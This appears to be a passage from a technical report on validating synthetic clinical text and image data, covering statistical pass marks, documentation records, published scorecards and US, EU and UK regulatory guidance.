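Developers who replace real data with synthetic data usually do so because they cannot get real records, so they have none to test on either. The hospital that holds the records can run the test for them by training a model on the synthetic dataset, scoring it on patients whose records were withheld from the generator, and publishing the results with the dataset.

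Synthetic data used for validation must meet the strictest standard, because no later check will catch its errors before the product reaches a clinic. If a company trains a product on bad synthetic data, a test on real patients will expose the problem. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* likewise states that test data must meet stricter requirements than training data and must represent the patients the product is for.

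The best argument for synthetic test data comes from imaging. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) describes a simulated trial that compared two kinds of mammography and reached the same result as a clinical study of hundreds of women. *T-SYNTH* (2026), a set of synthetic breast images from the US Food and Drug Administration, is in the agency's catalog of tools for assessing new devices. But physicists understand how X-rays pass through tissue well enough to simulate it, and nobody has an equally good theory of how a stroke changes the way a person describes a picture.

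Synthetic text can still have a smaller role in validation. The radiology review also covers tests that check a known trend, such as how a program's performance changes with the size of a mass. A developer of speech-scoring software could delete progressively more informative words from real transcripts and check that the score falls each time. Such a test can reveal that the software is faulty, but it cannot establish how accurate working software is.

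### Setting pass marks before looking at the data

The pass marks for a synthetic dataset need to be written down and dated before anyone generates the data, because a reviewer who has already seen the results can nearly always find a standard that the dataset meets.

Two groups of real patients at the same severity level differ by chance, so the size of that difference can serve as a standard for judging synthetic transcripts. The reviewer takes the real transcripts at one level, one per speaker, and uses a program to split them at random into two halves a thousand times, recording the difference between the halves on the chosen measure each time. The pass mark is the difference that 95% of the splits stay below. The reviewer then compares one batch of synthetic transcripts, the same size as a half, with one real half on the same measure.

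The invented speakers in the severity test had average CIU percentages of 64 at the moderate level and 48 at the severe level, with a standard deviation of 16. If 64 real severe speakers are split into two halves of 32, the difference between the halves' averages has a standard error of 16 × √(1/32 + 1/32) = 4 points. The pass mark is therefore 1.96 × 4, or about 7.8 points.

Now suppose that a faulty generator writes moderate speech and labels it severe. Its average is 16 points too high.

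| Real severe speakers | Speakers in each half | Pass mark | Chance that the faulty generator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 7.8 points | 2% |
| 24 | 12 | 12.8 points | 31% |
| 12 | 6 | 18.1 points | 59% |

The pass mark gets more lenient as the real data gets scarcer. With only 12 severe speakers, a reviewer would approve the faulty generator more often than not. One remedy is to limit the pass mark to, for example, half the real gap between neighboring levels, which is 8 points here. If the pass mark exceeds the limit, the result is "cannot tell", which does not count as a pass.

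The spread of scores needs its own pass mark. With 64 speakers, the standard deviations of two halves of the real data would usually differ by less than about 6 points. A generator with the right average but a standard deviation of 4 instead of 16 would be off by 12 points and fail.

Using many pass marks creates the opposite problem of rejecting good generators. With three measures at four severity levels there are 12 checks, and if they are independent, a perfect generator fails at least one of them 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The reviewer should choose one or two main measures in advance, or set each pass mark at the difference that 99.5% of splits stay below, which cuts the chance of any false failure across the 12 checks to about 6%. With stricter pass marks, the reviewer needs more real speakers to detect a bad generator.

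Published advice on thresholds is mixed. *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) suggests taking them from clinical knowledge or a reference dataset. In its example, real data scores between 80 and 85 for variety, so a synthetic set scoring 80 or more is "good", 70 to 80 is "moderate" and anything lower is "low". That rule has no upper limit, so a set of rambling transcripts with a score of 99 would also be "good", although the same paper advises keeping variety within a range. The split-half mark can be used to identify variety that is too high as well as too low.

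Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Fidelity* that universal pass marks may not be appropriate, because the meaning of a score depends on the type of data, the features measured and the intended use. That is a good reason not to copy a pass mark from another project, but a reviewer can still set one for a single dataset and a single use.

### The record to keep

A short record lets the next user see what the dataset is fit for without repeating every check. The entries below are for an invented set of 2,000 aphasia transcripts.

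| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Generator and version | Exact model version, date of use, temperature 0.8, random seed |
| Prompts or rules | Full text of all four prompts, one per level, and of six earlier drafts |
| Source data | 40 real transcripts shown to the model as examples, with speaker codes; none of these speakers is in the test set |
| Intended severity mix | 25% at each level; the clinic's real mix is 45% mild, 30% moderate, 15% severe and 10% very severe |
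| Rejected samples | 600 of 2,600: 20 mild, 60 moderate, 170 severe and 350 very severe |
| Results per level | Average and spread beside the real figures, number of real speakers, and pass, fail or cannot tell |
| Known gaps | Nobody who says fewer than five words; no bilingual speakers |
| Permitted uses | Software testing; classroom use after an instructor has read each transcript |

Of all the entries in the documentation, developers are most likely to leave out the rejected samples. In this example, reviewers rejected 4% of the mild transcripts and 41% of the very severe ones, so the generator performs worst where real data is also scarcest. If reviewers rejected very severe transcripts because they were hard to follow, they may have removed the most realistic ones.

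The earlier drafts of the prompts matter because a developer who tries seven prompts and keeps the first that passes has given a faulty generator seven chances to pass by luck. The remedy is to hold back data from some real speakers and test the final version on it once.

Recording the intended mix lets later users restore the real proportions by weighting. The exact model version matters because developers update hosted models, and a new version can respond differently to the same prompt.

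Few published datasets come with this much evidence. Of the 59 studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 44% had people assess the data, 27% used metrics computed on the data, and 14% had a language model evaluate it. The review found no standard protocol. About half the studies made their data accessible, so outsiders often cannot run the missing checks.

### Published scorecards

Researchers at the FDA have produced the most detailed scorecards for synthetic medical data. Zamzmi's team proposed seven criteria and a "card" for each dataset, and *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation* presents a later version of the framework. The criteria are general enough to apply to text, but a dataset could meet them and still have the faults that matter most in text.

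| Criterion | What it covers | Its limits for clinical text |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely the synthetic distribution matches the real one | Text embeddings may barely register a "no" before a symptom |
| Coverage | Range and variety | For notes, the proposed measure is variability of words, which rewards an inflated vocabulary |
| Constraint | Violations of clinical or anatomical rules | Can check that symptoms fit the diagnosis, but not how ill the patient sounds |
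| Completeness | Missing fields and details | Finds a missing severity label, but not a wrong one |
| Consistency | Whether quality holds across subgroups and over time | Finds a lost severity gradient only if severity levels are the subgroups |
| Compliance | Privacy, file formats and regulation | Does not concern clinical accuracy |
| Comprehension | Clarity of the documentation | Clear documentation can describe a poor dataset |

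Zamzmi and colleagues do address generated text. In one of their examples, a language model's summary of a patient record includes leg swelling that is not in the record. Common measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that two texts share, can miss the made-up detail because the rest of the summary matches.

Their card also has sections for testing on a clinical task, ratings by human readers, and a description of the real reference data, including how common the disease is. Those sections could hold most of the record above, but the template has no line for the severity mix or rejected samples, so a developer has to add them.

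*Beyond Fidelity*, from November 2026, presents free software that computes five of the criteria and reports documentation quality as a checklist. It leaves compliance to whoever supplies the dataset. The software handles only images, and it measures consistency more narrowly than the original definition, by comparing how complete the records are across subgroups. A dataset with every field filled in would therefore score well on consistency even if its severe cases looked mild.

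The worked examples suggest that a scorecard can catch a dataset that covers too little of the real range. Kahaki's team simulated 1,000 contrast-enhanced head scans by varying one detailed digital head model, then compared them with scans of real patients. The synthetic scans covered only a small part of the real range, and their similarity score was 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match. In another test, synthetic images of tumor tissue matched real ones well, but 44% of their accompanying data was missing, compared with 12% for the patients. The tissue test was fairly easy because the generator had started from outlines of cells in the same 16 real images used as the reference.

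Kahaki and colleagues state that their results do not establish that any of the datasets suits a clinical task, and they are still analyzing how the scores relate to model performance. Early evidence from radiomics, which turns medical images into tables of numbers, is discouraging. According to OC Academy's summary of a June 2026 paper by García-Hidalgo and colleagues, quality scores for synthetic data across 50 public datasets did not predict whether the data would improve a model tested on simulated outside data. Any apparent link disappeared when the researchers compared datasets made by the same generator. A developer choosing between two versions of one generator, the choice developers face most often, would therefore learn little from such scores. The finding may not carry over to text, but it is a good reason not to let a scorecard replace a test on real patients.

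Reporting checklists fill some of the gaps. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, point developers to TRIPOD+AI, for reporting prediction models, and to the STANDING Together recommendations on representative health data. Neither is specific to synthetic data. Yalic, in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper from a European industry group, lists shared benchmarks and legal governance among the unsolved problems.

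### Statistical tests for synthetic images

In November 2026, statisticians from Virginia Tech and three other universities published a method for deciding whether synthetic images can replace patients' images in a clinical trial. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the method combines statistics with computational topology, which describes the shape of data through features such as connected regions and holes. The researchers tested it on synthetic and real mammograms at different radiation doses. They are discussing with the FDA how to adapt the method for evaluating devices before and after they go on sale.

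Yulia Gel, one of the researchers, says they want trials with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. This is the right aim, because it concerns the trial's conclusions and not just how the images look. The published account gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how often the method would pass a bad dataset.

An earlier method applied the same principle to brain scans. William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025) describes synthetic scans of people tapping their fingers, in which some areas of the brain that should have stayed dark lit up. The researchers then developed a transformation that made the synthetic images more like the real ones.

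Neither method works directly on text. A developer would first have to convert each transcript into numbers, and the result would depend on whether those numbers reflect severity. Text is also harder to repair after it is generated, because a transformation can adjust the brightness of a scan but can't make a simulated patient struggle to find words. The Virginia Tech group mentions language models only as a possible future use, for detecting false statements.

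### Binding rules and official guidance

None of the US, EU and UK documents below requires developers to test whether synthetic text preserves severity. The binding rules concern the finished device or data quality in general, and most advice specific to synthetic data is not binding.

In the US, the main document is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued for comment in January 2025. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to a guide by the consultant Chen (2026). Even a final version would only make recommendations, because FDA guidance creates no legal duties. The law requires companies to show that a device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

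In draft guidance, the FDA recommends that any synthetic data in a submission come with a comprehensive explanation of how the company generated it and why it is fit for purpose. The agency also recommends that companies describe patient characteristics, including disease severity, for both training and test data, and report results separately for such characteristics. A company that followed this advice would disclose how many of its records were severe and how well its product worked on severe patients. It would not have to measure whether its synthetic severe records resemble real ones, although the fit-for-purpose explanation is the natural place for that evidence.

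The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people developing the model and generally taking it from different clinical sites. It gives at least three US sites in different regions as an example of what may be appropriate.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering severity, since a dataset without severe cases does not represent a clinic that treats them. But the Act does not specify a metric or threshold.

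Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies the same quality standard to synthetic and real data. It mentions synthetic data only in a privacy provision, which lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Developers could therefore be expected to try synthetic data first when looking for bias, even though the generator may have erased the difference between groups. The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so manufacturers should check whether that date still applies.

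In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding. According to the *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), manufacturers must manage risks throughout a product's life and show that it performs as intended without compromising safety. The agency acknowledges that the regulations were not designed with generative AI in mind.

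Reich and colleagues wrote the UK's most detailed advice on synthetic data, for an expert group that the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, convened. It is not official guidance, and it leaves free text and images out of scope. It sorts projects by how heavily they rely on synthetic data:

1. Synthetic data supplements an already large real dataset.
2. Synthetic data, together with expert knowledge or models of the disease process, fills gaps in real data.
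3. The developer generates extra records because real data is limited.
4. The evidence is mainly synthetic, with no additional real-world evidence.

The group advises relying less on synthetic data for higher-risk devices, and says that in most cases evidence for regulators should not be purely synthetic. It considers testing on unseen real data the gold standard but accepts that a manufacturer might justify a synthetic test set. Its questions for manufacturers cover the source data, the generator's assumptions, relationships between variables, leakage between training and test data, and model collapse. None of the questions is about severity, although a manufacturer could raise it under those on representativeness and rare cases.

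The group recommends putting fidelity ahead of privacy techniques that blur the data during generation, and suggests protecting patients by restricting who can use the synthetic records. This would help preserve severe cases, because blurring tends to remove rare patients first. But the most faithful datasets may then not be public, which would trouble hospitals that want to share data.

The group also encourages manufacturers to collect real-world results over the five years before a device needs recertification, to resolve doubts left by synthetic data. For software that grades severity, those results would be useful only if clinicians recorded each patient's severity independently of the software.

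Duke University's *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (2025) reports that the research data service of the UK regulator, the MHRA, wants to validate synthetic data for enlarging trial samples and for serving as a comparison group. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, on a scheme in which companies work through regulatory problems with the agency, includes a case study with Philips on generating, assessing and validating synthetic data for AutoImpression, which drafts the conclusions of radiology reports.
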